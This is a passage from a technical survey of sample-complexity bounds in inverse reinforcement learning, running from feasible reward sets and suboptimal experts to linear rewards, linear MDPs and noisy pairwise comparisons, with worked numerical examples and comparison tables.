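For a problem with H = 10, S = 100, A = 4 and δ = 0.01, the factor H³SA is 400,000 and the bracket is about 105. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 42 million divided by ε². At ε = 0.1 that is 4.2 billion queries, or about a million for each of the 4,000 entries in the reward table. The theorem requires H ≥ 12, and for H = 12 its explicit constants reduce the number of necessary queries to about 1.5 million.

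Metelli and colleagues prove an upper bound for a simple method that grows at the same rate as the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. The method queries every combination of state, action and step once per round and computes a confidence width for each, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of queries. The widths are largest at early steps, where an error affects more of the remaining return. The method stops when every width is below ε. However, at H = 12 and ε = 0.1 the upper bound is about 6 × 10¹¹ queries, some 400,000 times the lower bound.

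In the bracket, the log(1/δ) term comes from a hard problem in which one action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a particular state, and the learner has to find that action. The S term comes from a second hard problem, in which the expert's action leads to many next states with equal probability, while another action makes half of them slightly more likely and the other half slightly less. The number of clearly different ways to choose the halves is exponential in S. The bound from Fano's inequality again depends on the logarithm of this number, which gives the factor of S.

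### Most of the cost is learning the environment

The bound above already assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy. All the queries go into learning the transition probabilities.

The formula for feasible rewards, which includes the expected value of the next state, shows why this takes so many samples. If the state values are fixed in advance, the learner only has to estimate this one average for each state, action and step, and the accuracy of that estimate doesn't depend on the number of possible next states. But the feasible set contains a reward for every choice of values. The learner has to be accurate for the least favourable choice, so it has to estimate the entire distribution over next states, which adds the extra factor of S.

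By comparison, learning what the expert does takes few queries. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and step, one query per state and step is enough, or SH = 1,000 queries in the example. An expert who randomises between equally good actions takes more queries. The feasible set depends only on which actions the expert ever takes, not how often. If the expert takes every optimal action at least 10% of the time, the chance of missing a particular one in 44 queries is below 1%. Metelli and colleagues prove that the problem is unlearnable without some such minimum, because an action can be optimal and still almost never appear.

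The number of queries about the expert also doesn't depend on ε. If a programmer can read the transition probabilities from the simulator's code, the learner needs only these queries. Otherwise, the learner can often estimate the probabilities without the expert by using a fast simulator, which can answer a billion queries, far more than a human technician could.

The feasible set can be harder to estimate when the reward has fewer free parameters. Suppose two actions lead to either a red room or a blue room. The expert's action leads to the red room with probability 0.501 and the other action with probability 0.5. If the reward depends only on the room, the expert's choice implies that red is at least as good as blue. A learner that estimates 0.499 instead of 0.501 concludes the reverse, and the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets is at least 1 however small the error.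 If the reward can also depend on the action, a small bonus for the expert's action makes up for the error.

Metelli and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind, another for rewards that stay the same at every step, and a third for rewards with a required margin. Their bounds therefore apply to the unrestricted table and don't automatically hold for a smaller one. Komanduru and Honorio assumed a margin for state-based rewards because of the same instability.

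Estimating the feasible set is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because it covers all rewards at once. Metelli and colleagues note that the powers of H and the linear dependence on A are also common in ordinary reinforcement learning. They find the same two-part bracket in reward-free exploration, where a learner explores an environment to be able to optimise any reward it is later given.

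### Recorded data and free exploration

Without a simulator, a learner sees only states that some policy reaches. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study learning from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and learning by exploring the environment. In both cases, the learner also sees at every step either the expert's action in that state or whether the action taken is one the expert would take.

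Their offline algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), estimates the transition probabilities and then lowers each reward by enough to cover the likely estimation error. With high probability, no estimated reward then exceeds the true one. Without this correction, an agent optimising the learned reward could favour states whose rewards look high only because the data on them are poor. The learned reward counts as accurate if the returns it predicts differ from the true ones by at most ε on average over the states that a chosen evaluation policy visits.

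RLP needs a number of recorded episodes of order

H⁴SC* log N / ε²,

where C* measures how well the data cover the states and actions of the evaluation policy. If every episode comes from the expert and accuracy matters only where the expert goes, C* is 1 and H³ replaces H⁴. This reward can still be badly wrong in states the expert avoids.

N is a covering number, the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the value functions that generate the feasible rewards. (The theorem uses the smaller radius ε/H, which changes only a logarithmic term.) If each of 100 states can have any value between −10 and 10, covering the value functions takes about 10²⁰⁰ balls of radius 0.1, but log N is only 460. In general, log N is at most of order S, up to logarithmic factors, and it can be much smaller if the value functions lie in a low-dimensional space.

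Zhao and colleagues conclude that, apart from the factor log N, the rate resembles that of ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Their claim that IRL is "no harder than standard RL" therefore holds for one reward or a few, but the bound for the whole feasible set is larger by a factor of up to order S.

The online algorithm, Reward Learning with Exploration (RLE), first explores without a reward and then runs RLP on the resulting data. Its guarantee holds for every evaluation policy, and the number of actions A replaces C*. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is the same as in the offline setting.

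The table compares the requirements for the whole feasible set with H = 10, S = 100, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The three settings measure accuracy differently.

| Data | Unit | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Queries | H³S²A/ε² = 4 × 10⁹ | H³S²A/ε² = 4 × 10⁹ |
| Recorded trajectories, C* = 1 | Episodes | H⁴S²/ε² = 10¹⁰ | H²S min(S, A)/ε² = 4 × 10⁶ |
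| Free exploration | Episodes | H⁴S²A/ε² = 4 × 10¹⁰ | H³SA min(S, A)/ε² = 1.6 × 10⁸ |

Zhao and colleagues describe their upper bounds as nearly optimal, but the dependence on S matches that of the lower bounds only if there are at least as many actions as states, which is unusual. In the example, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 2,500 offline and 250 online. Zhao and colleagues attribute the term min(S, A) in the lower bounds to technicalities of their construction and leave open whether S could replace it.

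The online upper bound also applies only when ε is at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ here. For any realistic accuracy, exploration can take more samples than the data collection that follows it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the number in the table.

The earlier algorithm AceIRL, from *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also explores without a simulator. Metelli and colleagues give its sample complexity as H⁵SA/ε², while Zhao and colleagues give H⁴S²A/ε². The difference in H disappears if the first figure counts single steps and the second counts whole episodes. The second figure has an extra factor of S because Zhao and colleagues require accuracy for all value functions at once, while the first compares the recovered set with a single reference reward. Active exploration therefore needs an extra factor of S over ordinary reinforcement learning only when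 it must be accurate for the whole set of rewards.

AceIRL's measure of accuracy is also weaker. Zhao and colleagues construct pairs of problems at distance 0 by AceIRL's measure and distance 1 by their own. A learner could therefore have zero error by AceIRL's measure and still return rewards far from the true ones.

### Experts who are not optimal

A suboptimal expert can also narrow down the reward if we know a limit on how much return they lose. In the two-room example with the reward for staying at the dock fixed at c = 1, the optimal expert leaves the reward for moving, m, anywhere between −9 and 1. Suppose a second robot starts in the hall and moves back and forth forever. Its return is 10m, while going to the dock and staying there returns m + 9. If we know that this robot loses at most 4.5, then 9 − 9m ≤ 4.5, so m is at least 0.5. This tells us that the reward for moving is positive,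 which we could not learn from the optimal expert. If we only know that the robot loses at most 90, then m is at least −9, which we already knew.

According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), Poiani and colleagues showed that suboptimal experts shrink the feasible set, but they assumed that an optimal expert is also available. The 2026 paper drops this assumption and gives each demonstrator a declared limit on their loss. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but not enlarge it.

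The set certainly shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time on unfamiliar actions. Let Z be the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited. A reward that gives 1/Z to each of these pairs and 0 to the rest makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, since they never leave the rewarded pairs. A new demonstrator who spends a share q of their discounted time elsewhere loses q/Z under this reward. If their declared limit is below q/Z, the learner can discard this reward. With Z = 100 and q = 0.2, the limit has to be below 0.002. The entries of the reward table sum to 1, so this limit is less extreme than it sounds.

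The 2026 paper also gives two conditions, either of which ensures that the unseen optimal policy is nearly optimal under the remaining rewards. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared loss. The second is that the demonstrators together provide enough information to rule out every seriously wrong reward. This second condition can hold even if every demonstrator performs poorly, but it requires declared limits close to their actual losses. Such limits provide information about the true reward that the demonstrations don't contain.

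An experiment in a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals tests both conditions. Demonstrators who don't know about a portal behave as if it didn't exist. The learner receives 100 trajectories from each demonstrator. The error is the loss of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps. The comparison method is maximum-entropy IRL, which fits a soft-optimal policy to the data.

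| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knows a single portal, none of them behaves well overall, but together they reveal all 20 portals. The maximum-entropy method barely benefits from combining them because it tends to assign high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them walk past any given portal. The feasible-set method used the same declared limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator, so rough limits can be good enough. When no limits are available, the paper suggests tuning them, which weakens the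 guarantee.

These guarantees assume exact knowledge of how often each demonstrator visits each state and action. The paper refers to earlier work for the number of trajectories needed to estimate these frequencies. It therefore leaves open whether IRL from suboptimal experts needs more data than ordinary reinforcement learning.

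## Bounds for demonstrations when the reward is linear in d features

When the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the expert's return depends on their behaviour only through the d feature expectations μ_E. The learner therefore has to estimate only d averages from the demonstrations, rather than the expert's choice in each of the S states. Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities, and we do the same until we discuss large state spaces.

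### Estimating d averages

Suppose each feature lies between 0 and 1. The discounted sum of one feature along a trajectory then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The learner averages these sums over m independent expert trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of bounded quantities strays far from its expectation. For each feature i it gives

P( |μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ| > t ) ≤ 2 exp( −2mt²(1 − γ)² ).

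The probability that at least one of the d averages is off by more than t is at most d times as large. Setting this product equal to δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2d/δ) / (2t²(1 − γ)²).

If every average is within t of its expectation, the Euclidean distance between μ̂ and μ_E is at most t√d. To keep this distance below ε/2 we need t = ε/(2√d), and the requirement becomes

m ≥ (2d / (ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2d/δ).

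This is Abbeel and Ng's bound. The other half of ε covers the search for a policy. Their algorithm looks for weights under which the expert has a higher return than every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until a mixture of its policies has feature expectations within ε/2 of the estimate. The mixture's return is then within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1.

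That many trajectories are enough to learn a good policy, but the bound does not guarantee recovery of w*. In the delivery robot example, the learner gave carpet a positive weight even though it had the exact value of μ_E, so more trajectories would not have helped.

### A game against the weights

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game between the learner, who chooses a policy or a mixture of policies, and an opponent, who chooses the weights. The learner maximises its advantage over the expert under the least favourable weights:

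v = max over π of min over w of w · (μ(π) − μ_E).

The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad, or else include every feature with both signs, which doubles d. If the learner can copy the expert, v is at least 0.

The learner can also do better than the expert. Suppose a careless technician takes 8 steps on carpet and 1 among people, and delivers only half of the parcels. We count carpet and people as negative features, so the robot's carpet route beats the technician by 4 on carpet, 1 on people and 0.5 on deliveries. The opponent minimizes this advantage by putting all the weight on deliveries, so the robot gains at least 0.5 whatever the true weights are. A learner that only matches the technician's feature expectations would also deliver only half of the parcels.

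Because the weights sum to 1, the error in the expert's estimated return is at most the largest error in any single average. It is therefore enough to take t = ε/2, without the factor √d, and the requirement falls to

m ≥ (2 / (ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2d/δ).

The dependence on d is now only logarithmic, but part of this gain depends on how we scale the weights. If 1,000 features have equal weights and the weight vector has length 1, each weight is about 0.032 and they sum to about 32. Dividing the weights by 32 makes them sum to 1, but it also divides every return by 32. To keep the same accuracy in the original units, the learner needs an ε 32 times smaller, which takes about 1,000 times as many trajectories and brings back the factor of d. The logarithmic bound therefore helps most when most of the weight is on a few features.

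### Twenty billion demonstrations

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* uses Abbeel and Ng's formula to argue that human values can be learned only if they have few dimensions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it compares 10 features with 1,000 and concludes that complex values would take at least 20 billion demonstrations. An opening note expresses confidence in the argument's direction but not in its numbers.

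The table recalculates them and adds the requirement from the game formulation.

| γ | ε | Abbeel and Ng, d = 10 | Abbeel and Ng, d = 1,000 | Game, d = 10 | Game, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁵ |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
| 0.99 | 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 1,200 | 2,100 |

The arithmetic in the post is right. Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number of demonstrations required by 177, which the post rounds to 200. A factor of 100 comes from d and a factor of about 1.8 from the logarithm, so the requirement grows as d log d, not exponentially.

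ε is an absolute amount of return, although the post describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance of regret. If rewards go up to 1 and γ is 0.99, returns can reach 100, so ε = 0.1 is a tolerance of 0.1%. A 10% tolerance is ε = 10, as in the last row. With 1,000 features, that requires 2.1 million trajectories, or about 2,100 with the game formulation.

The words "at least" are also wrong, because the formula gives a sufficient number of trajectories, and the necessary number can be far smaller. In the delivery robot's building, every move succeeds and the technician always takes the same route, so one demonstration gives μ_E exactly, however many features there are. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for this lack of variation because it uses only the range of each feature sum.

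Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that uses the variance instead. For weight vectors of length at most 1, and apart from a smaller term, it requires

n ≥ 8 · (total variance of the d feature sums) · ln(2/δ) / ε².

In the worst case, each feature sum has a standard deviation of 50, half its range, and 1,000 features require 7.4 billion trajectories at ε = 0.1. If the standard deviation is 5, they require 74 million.

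Abbeel and Ng also assume that the features are known. Even if evolution did compress human motivation into ten dimensions, a learner would still have to find out which ten, and the formula does not account for that search. A comment under the post cites, as evidence for few dimensions, language models in which a single direction of internal activity controls good and bad behaviour. Another commenter replies that such a direction only indicates how a model scores its current thoughts on a standard it has already learned. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but a single number would not be enough to explain elephants to an alien.

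### How fast the weights converge

To recover the weights themselves, the learner needs an expert whose mistakes carry information. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study soft-optimal experts with a fixed horizon and a linear reward. Their method chooses the weights that minimise

L(w) = J*(w) − w · μ̂_E,

where J*(w) is the largest return plus entropy bonus that any policy can obtain under w. The loss measures how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible behaviour under w. It is convex, and its slope at w is the difference between the feature expectations of the soft-optimal policy for w and those of the demonstrations. At the minimum the two agree, unless a limit on the size of the weights gets in the way.

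The demonstrations enter this loss only through the linear term. If the estimate μ̂_E is off by Δ, the loss tilts by w · Δ. Let K be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the true minimum w*, which describes its curvature in each direction. The tilt moves the minimum by about K⁻¹Δ, so

(ŵ − w*)ᵀ K (ŵ − w*) ≈ Δᵀ K⁻¹ Δ.

With n trajectories, the average of the right-hand side is d⋆/n, where d⋆ is the trace of ΣK⁻¹ and Σ is the covariance matrix of the expert's feature sums. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call d⋆ the effective dimension.

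If the environment is deterministic and the expert is exactly soft-optimal for some w, then Σ = λK, where λ is the weight of the entropy bonus. This holds because changing the weights shifts a soft-optimal policy's expected features in proportion to how much those features already vary. The effective dimension is therefore λd, and the squared error in the curvature norm approaches λd/n, so the number of trajectories needed for a given error grows in proportion to d.

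The theorem turns this approximation into a guarantee for finite n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error in the curvature norm is at most a constant times

d⋆ log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(κn²),

where B is the largest possible length of a vector of feature sums and κ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. Earlier analyses gave a rate of only 1/√n for the excess loss, which near the minimum is proportional to this squared error. The weight error itself, without the square, still falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. The theorem does not require the expert to visit every state. It also holds for an expert who is not soft-optimal under any weights, in which case w* stands for the weights whose policy comes closest to the expert's.

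Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a local lower bound. It holds around any weight vector for which the loss is curved in every direction, even if the learner is told that the true weights lie in some small neighbourhood of that vector. For large enough n, every method has a squared error of at least cλd/n with probability at least one half for some weights in that neighbourhood. The constant c is about 0.00014, so the lower bound matches the upper bound in growth rate but not in actual size.

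The proof again uses Fano's inequality, with at least 8ᵈ well-separated weight vectors in the neighbourhood, each defining a candidate reward. The number of trajectories depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it is linear in d.

### Directions the data barely constrain

The curvature norm discounts errors in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so the error in a particular weight can be large even when the error in this norm is small. For example, suppose every delivery passes two junctions. The expert can cross a carpet or go round it at the first, and push through a crowd or go round it at the second. Going round has reward 0, the weights are −1 for the carpet and −7 for the crowd, and λ = 1. The expert then crosses the carpet 27% of the time and pushes through the crowd 0.09% of the time.

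| Feature | True weight | Curvature | Typical error after 10,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | −1 | 0.197 | 0.02 |
| Crowd | −7 | 0.0009 | 0.33 |

Each weight contributes the same 1/10,000 to the squared error in the curvature norm, but the plain squared error is about 200 times as large for the crowd weight, because the learner has seen the expert enter the crowd only about nine times. In the same building the error hardly matters, because a robot with a crowd weight of −6.7 or −7.3 also almost never enters. In a building where the detour has a reward of −7, a robot with the true weights would enter the crowd half the time, while one with a typical error would enter 42% or 58% of the time.

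If the expert became more reliable, the curvature would shrink further. A perfectly optimal expert would never enter the crowd, so the learner could infer only that the weight is not positive. In the extreme case, some combination of the features amounts to potential shaping, so the loss is flat in that direction and no amount of data determines the weights along it. The theorem then applies to the remaining directions.

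For the plain Euclidean error, the dependence on d can also be worse. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the feature sums keep the same maximum length B as we add features. The eigenvalues of K add up to at most B²/λ, so with more features they must become smaller on average. The plain squared error for large n is λ/n times the sum of their reciprocals, which is at least

λ²d² / (B²n).

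In this case, the plain error grows at least quadratically in d, while the error in the curvature norm grows linearly. If each feature sum has a fixed range, B² can grow in proportion to d, and the lower bound on the plain error becomes linear in d. Both lower bounds are polynomial, but κ can be arbitrarily small even for d = 2, as in the crowd example, so the plain error has no upper bound that depends on d alone.

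The guarantee also requires a minimum n that depends on κ. For the two junctions, with δ = 0.05 and the explicit constants in the proof, this minimum is about 325,000 demonstrations. In a deterministic environment, the minimum is proportional to d/κ and grows at least as fast as d², because κ is at most B²/(λd).

The flat directions do not affect a learner that only has to imitate the expert in the same environment. In the deterministic case, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions approaches d/(2n), which is 0.005 with 10 features and 1,000 demonstrations.

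### When chance affects the demonstrations

Randomness in the environment raises the effective dimension above λd. Suppose now that each demonstration passes only one junction, which is the carpet in 99% of cases and the crowd in 1%, and that both weights are 0, so the expert goes through half of the time. The effective dimension is then 3 instead of 2. In 1,000 demonstrations, the expert meets the crowd about ten times on average. If they meet it 15 times and so go through it more often, the method treats the extra entries as evidence that they like crowds, because it compares their entries with the number expected from ten meetings. The expected squared error in the crowd weight is about 0.8, although 0.4 is possible.

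When only the starting state is random, the learner can avoid this loss by using the observed starting states instead of their known probabilities. The effect of randomness later in the trajectory is harder to remove. Maximum likelihood fits the policy to the expert's choices in the states the expert visited, and its effective dimension corresponds to d without the extra term. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step example in which its loss function is not convex, so a search can get stuck at the wrong weights. They leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally feasible in random environments.

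### Demonstrations only after a mistake

The weight on crowds matters little until the robot moves to a building where the detour is long, and a demonstration there would reveal much more about that weight. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses this fact to limit the number of demonstrations. A person has a fixed but unknown reward, such as a concern for pedestrians, and each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking the car. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy earns over ε less than the optimal policy, the person is surprised and demonstrates the optimal one. Sample complexity here is the number of surprises, and each demonstration shows how often the optimal policy visits each state, not just a single trajectory.

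The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the weights not yet ruled out, and follows the policy that is optimal for the weights at its centre. A surprise shows that the demonstrated policy is better than the learner's under the true weights, although it is not better under the weights at the centre. The true weights therefore lie in one half of the ellipsoid, which the learner encloses in a new, smaller ellipsoid. Each surprise shrinks the volume by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))), which is only about 4% when d = 10.

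If every weight lies between −1 and 1, the first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d. The learner never discards weights that differ from the truth by less than ε/2 in every coordinate, so the volume can't fall below that of a ball of radius ε/4. The ratio of these two volumes is (4√d/ε)ᵈ, and its logarithm limits the number of surprises to

2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε).

The bound is about 1,065 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1, and about 14 million for d = 1,000 with the same ε. The volume ratio is exponential in d, but the bound is only of order d² log(d/ε) because each surprise removes a fixed fraction of the volume. If the feature values are averages over time and lie between −1 and 1, Amin and colleagues divide them by d before applying the bound, so ε must shrink by the same factor to describe the same loss, which changes only the logarithm.

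They also prove that an adversary who chooses the tasks can force any learner to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. The adversary asks about one weight at a time and sets the task's own reward so that, given what the learner knows, both actions are equally likely to be right. The learner is wrong half the time, and each answer halves the range of possible values for that weight. The two bounds differ by a factor of about d.

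If the learner can choose the tasks, on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations are enough to identify a reward table up to a constant, regardless of the number of states. In each state, the learner offers a choice between staying there and moving to a reference state with reward 0. The person's choice shows whether the unknown reward is above or below a threshold the learner sets through the task's reward. One demonstrated policy gives this comparison for all the states at once, so the size of each demonstration grows with the number of states. With 1,000 states, rewards between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.01, seven demonstrations are enough, but they contain 6,993 comparisons.

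The learner needs many more demonstrations when they are ordinary trajectories. Amin and colleagues let the person check each of the learner's actions and, after a bad one, demonstrate a trajectory from the state where it happened, because a trajectory from the usual starting state might never reach that state. The learner waits for a batch of these trajectories before it cuts the ellipsoid, and the number of mistakes for a reward table with d states rises to order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

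A learner that rarely surprises the person may still not have found the weights. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more. Amin and colleagues show that once no possible task could lead the learner to surprise the person again, the centre of the ellipsoid is within ε of the true weights in every coordinate. If the environment stays fixed and only the task's reward varies, the accuracy of the weights depends on how much the feature expectations of the available policies differ in each direction. The weights are hard to learn in any direction where these expectations barely differ, as was the case for the crowd weight.

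### Large state spaces

All these results assume that the learner knows how its actions affect the environment. When it doesn't, it has to explore, and a linear reward alone does not make exploration any cheaper. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, therefore study linear MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are also linear in the d known features:

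p_h(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ_h(s′) and r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h.

Here μ_h(s′) is a vector of unknown coefficients for each next state, not a feature expectation. The weights θ_h can differ across the H steps, so the reward has dH free parameters.

Even this much structure doesn't make the feasible set learnable in a large environment. Every method needs on the order of S samples of the expert's behaviour, for the reason given earlier: a single state where the expert acts differently can remove almost every reward from the set. If the learner knows the expert's policy, however, the number of exploration episodes it needs is at most of order

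H⁵d(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

which doesn't depend on S. For reward tables, most of the cost was learning the environment. In a large linear MDP, the obstacle is learning the expert's policy in every state.

With few features, the zero reward can also be the only one in the feasible set. Suppose the only feature is speed, and the task lasts one step. If the expert drives fast in one state and slowly in another, and both speeds were available in each, no non-zero weight on speed explains both choices. A slightly inaccurate choice of features can therefore leave the learner without a usable reward.

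Lazzati and colleagues replace membership of the feasible set with a degree of compatibility. The non-compatibility of a reward r is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible return under it:

C(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r).

They illustrate this with an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, and chooses the muffin.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
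|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly better | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Only soup is good | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly better, cake bad | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all of the last three rewards, but non-compatibility also distinguishes the small error in the second row from the large one in the third. The fourth reward scores as well as the second, although it is wrong about both the cake and the soup, because the expert's choice of the muffin doesn't show how those two compare.

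Non-compatibility C is the loss L(w) of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour without the entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the zero reward always minimises C, so minimising C is not enough to find a useful reward. C also shrinks when the reward is scaled down. Multiplying the third reward by 0.005, for example, reduces its C to 0.01 as well. A threshold on C is therefore meaningful only for rewards on a common scale. Lazzati and colleagues also offer a multiplicative definition.

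The CATY-IRL algorithm first explores the environment without using the demonstrations. Given a candidate reward, it estimates the best possible return from the exploration data and the expert's return from the demonstrations. The difference between the two is its estimate of the reward's non-compatibility C, and it accepts the reward if this estimate is at most a chosen threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all rewards under consideration are simultaneously within ε of their true values. If the threshold is ε, the algorithm then accepts the whole feasible set, and every reward it accepts has a non-compatibility of at most 2ε.

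The table shows the upper bounds for testing arbitrary rewards of each type, without constants and logarithmic factors. The numbers are for H = 10, A = 4, d = 10, ε = 0.1 and a million states.

| Known structure | Expert trajectories | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | H³SA/ε² = 4 × 10¹¹ | H³S²A/ε² = 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Linear reward | H³d/ε² = 10⁶ | H³S²A/ε² = 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Linear reward and transitions | H³d/ε² = 10⁶ | H⁵d²/ε² = 10⁹ |

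When the reward is linear, the number of expert trajectories needed does not depend on the number of states S, because the learner again needs only the expert's feature expectations. Making the amount of exploration independent of S also requires linear transitions. CATY-IRL succeeds where estimating the feasible set fails because an exceptional state now counts only in proportion to how often the expert visits it.

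A user still has to propose the rewards that CATY-IRL tests, and many incompatible rewards can pass. For environments without known structure, Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can explore with fewer episodes than CATY-IRL, up to logarithmic factors. They have no such lower bound for linear MDPs, but they conjecture that the factor d² is unavoidable there even with only a few rewards to test, because ordinary reinforcement learning in linear MDPs has a lower bound of this kind.

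## Bounds for trajectory comparisons

For a linear reward, each comparison of two trajectories gives one inequality in the weights. Let x be the feature sums of the first trajectory minus those of the second. The first trajectory is at least as good as the second exactly when

w · x ≥ 0.

If the person never makes a mistake, each answer rules out all weights on one side of the hyperplane w · x = 0. Noiseless comparisons can determine only the direction of w, not its length.

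### Chosen and random questions

With two weights, the direction is an angle between 0° and 360°. The first answer leaves half the circle. If the learner then always finds a pair of trajectories that splits the remaining wedge in half, ten answers leave a wedge of 360°/2¹⁰, or about 0.35°.

Random questions do far worse. If the feature differences are equally likely to point in any direction, then after n answers the nearest cut on each side of the true direction is 180°/(n + 1) away on average, so the wedge has an average width of 360°/(n + 1).

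| Comparisons | Wedge with chosen questions | Average wedge with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 11.25° | 60° |
| 10 | 0.35° | 32.7° |
| 20 | 0.0003° | 17.1° |

It takes 1,023 random comparisons to reach an average width of 0.35°, because most random cuts miss a narrow wedge.

With d weights, the learner can proceed one weight at a time. It asks d questions to find the sign of each weight and d − 1 more to find the largest in absolute value. The ratio of each remaining weight to the largest then lies between 0 and 1 in absolute value, and each further question about a ratio halves its interval. Intervals of width ε take

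2d − 1 + (d − 1) log₂(1/ε)

questions, which is of order d log(1/ε). For d = 10 and six halvings per ratio, this makes 73 questions and fixes the direction to within 1.4°. No method can do much better. After n yes-or-no answers, a learner can give at most 2ⁿ different estimates, and it needs at least (1/ε)^(d−1) of them to cover all combinations of ratios. It therefore has to ask at least (d − 1) log₂(1/ε) questions, or 54 in the example.

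When comparisons are chosen at random, let ε be the share of new random comparisons that the learned weights would get wrong. Only 1% of random comparisons distinguish two weight vectors that are 1.8° apart. Standard bounds for learning a linear classifier require on the order of d/ε comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is on the order of 1,000.

These rates assume that the person is always right. The rate for chosen questions also assumes that the learner can find a pair of trajectories with any feature difference. The delivery robot has only three possible courses, so the learner can ask only three different questions, and none of them isolates a single weight.

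### Noisy answers

Noise does the most damage to the questions that would be most useful without it. A question that cuts through the middle of a narrow wedge compares two trajectories with almost equal returns, so under the Bradley–Terry model the answer is almost a coin toss. For the tenth question in the two-weight example, with w and x of length 1 and β = 1, the true direction is at most 0.35° from the cut, so the returns differ by at most 0.006. Even at the largest difference, the learner would have to ask the same question about 290,000 times before the majority answer was right with 95% probability.

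It is more efficient to fit all the answers together. If we absorb β into the weights, the probability that the person prefers the first trajectory is σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. For n comparisons, let yᵢ be 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory of pair i and −1 otherwise. The maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ minimises

L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(yᵢ w · xᵢ).

This loss is convex in w. Direct preference optimisation also fits a Bradley–Terry likelihood, but without a separate reward model.

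Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of this estimate for linear rewards. Let M = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ be the covariance matrix of the feature differences. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(ŵ − w*)ᵀ (M + λI) (ŵ − w*) ≤ C · ( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

Here C is a constant, B is the maximum length of the weight vector, and λ is any positive number, or 0 if M is invertible. The constant γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible differences in return. It is at most 1/4 and shrinks exponentially as the range of returns grows.

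The factor d/n arises much as it did for demonstrations. Let g be the gradient of the loss at w* when λ = 0. Each of the d directions contributes at most 1/(4n) to the average of gᵀM⁻¹g, so this average is at most d/(4n). The curvature of the loss is at least γM, so the error of ŵ in the norm given by M is at most 2/γ times the norm of g given by M⁻¹. The average squared error is therefore at most d/(γ²n).

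An error of ε in this norm therefore requires on the order of d/ε² comparisons for fixed γ and δ. For comparisons of whole trajectories, Zhu and colleagues state the same rate in their summary. Their formal lemma has d log(1/δ) in place of d + log(1/δ), but both are linear in d.

| Answers | Questions | Order of the number needed | Meaning of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
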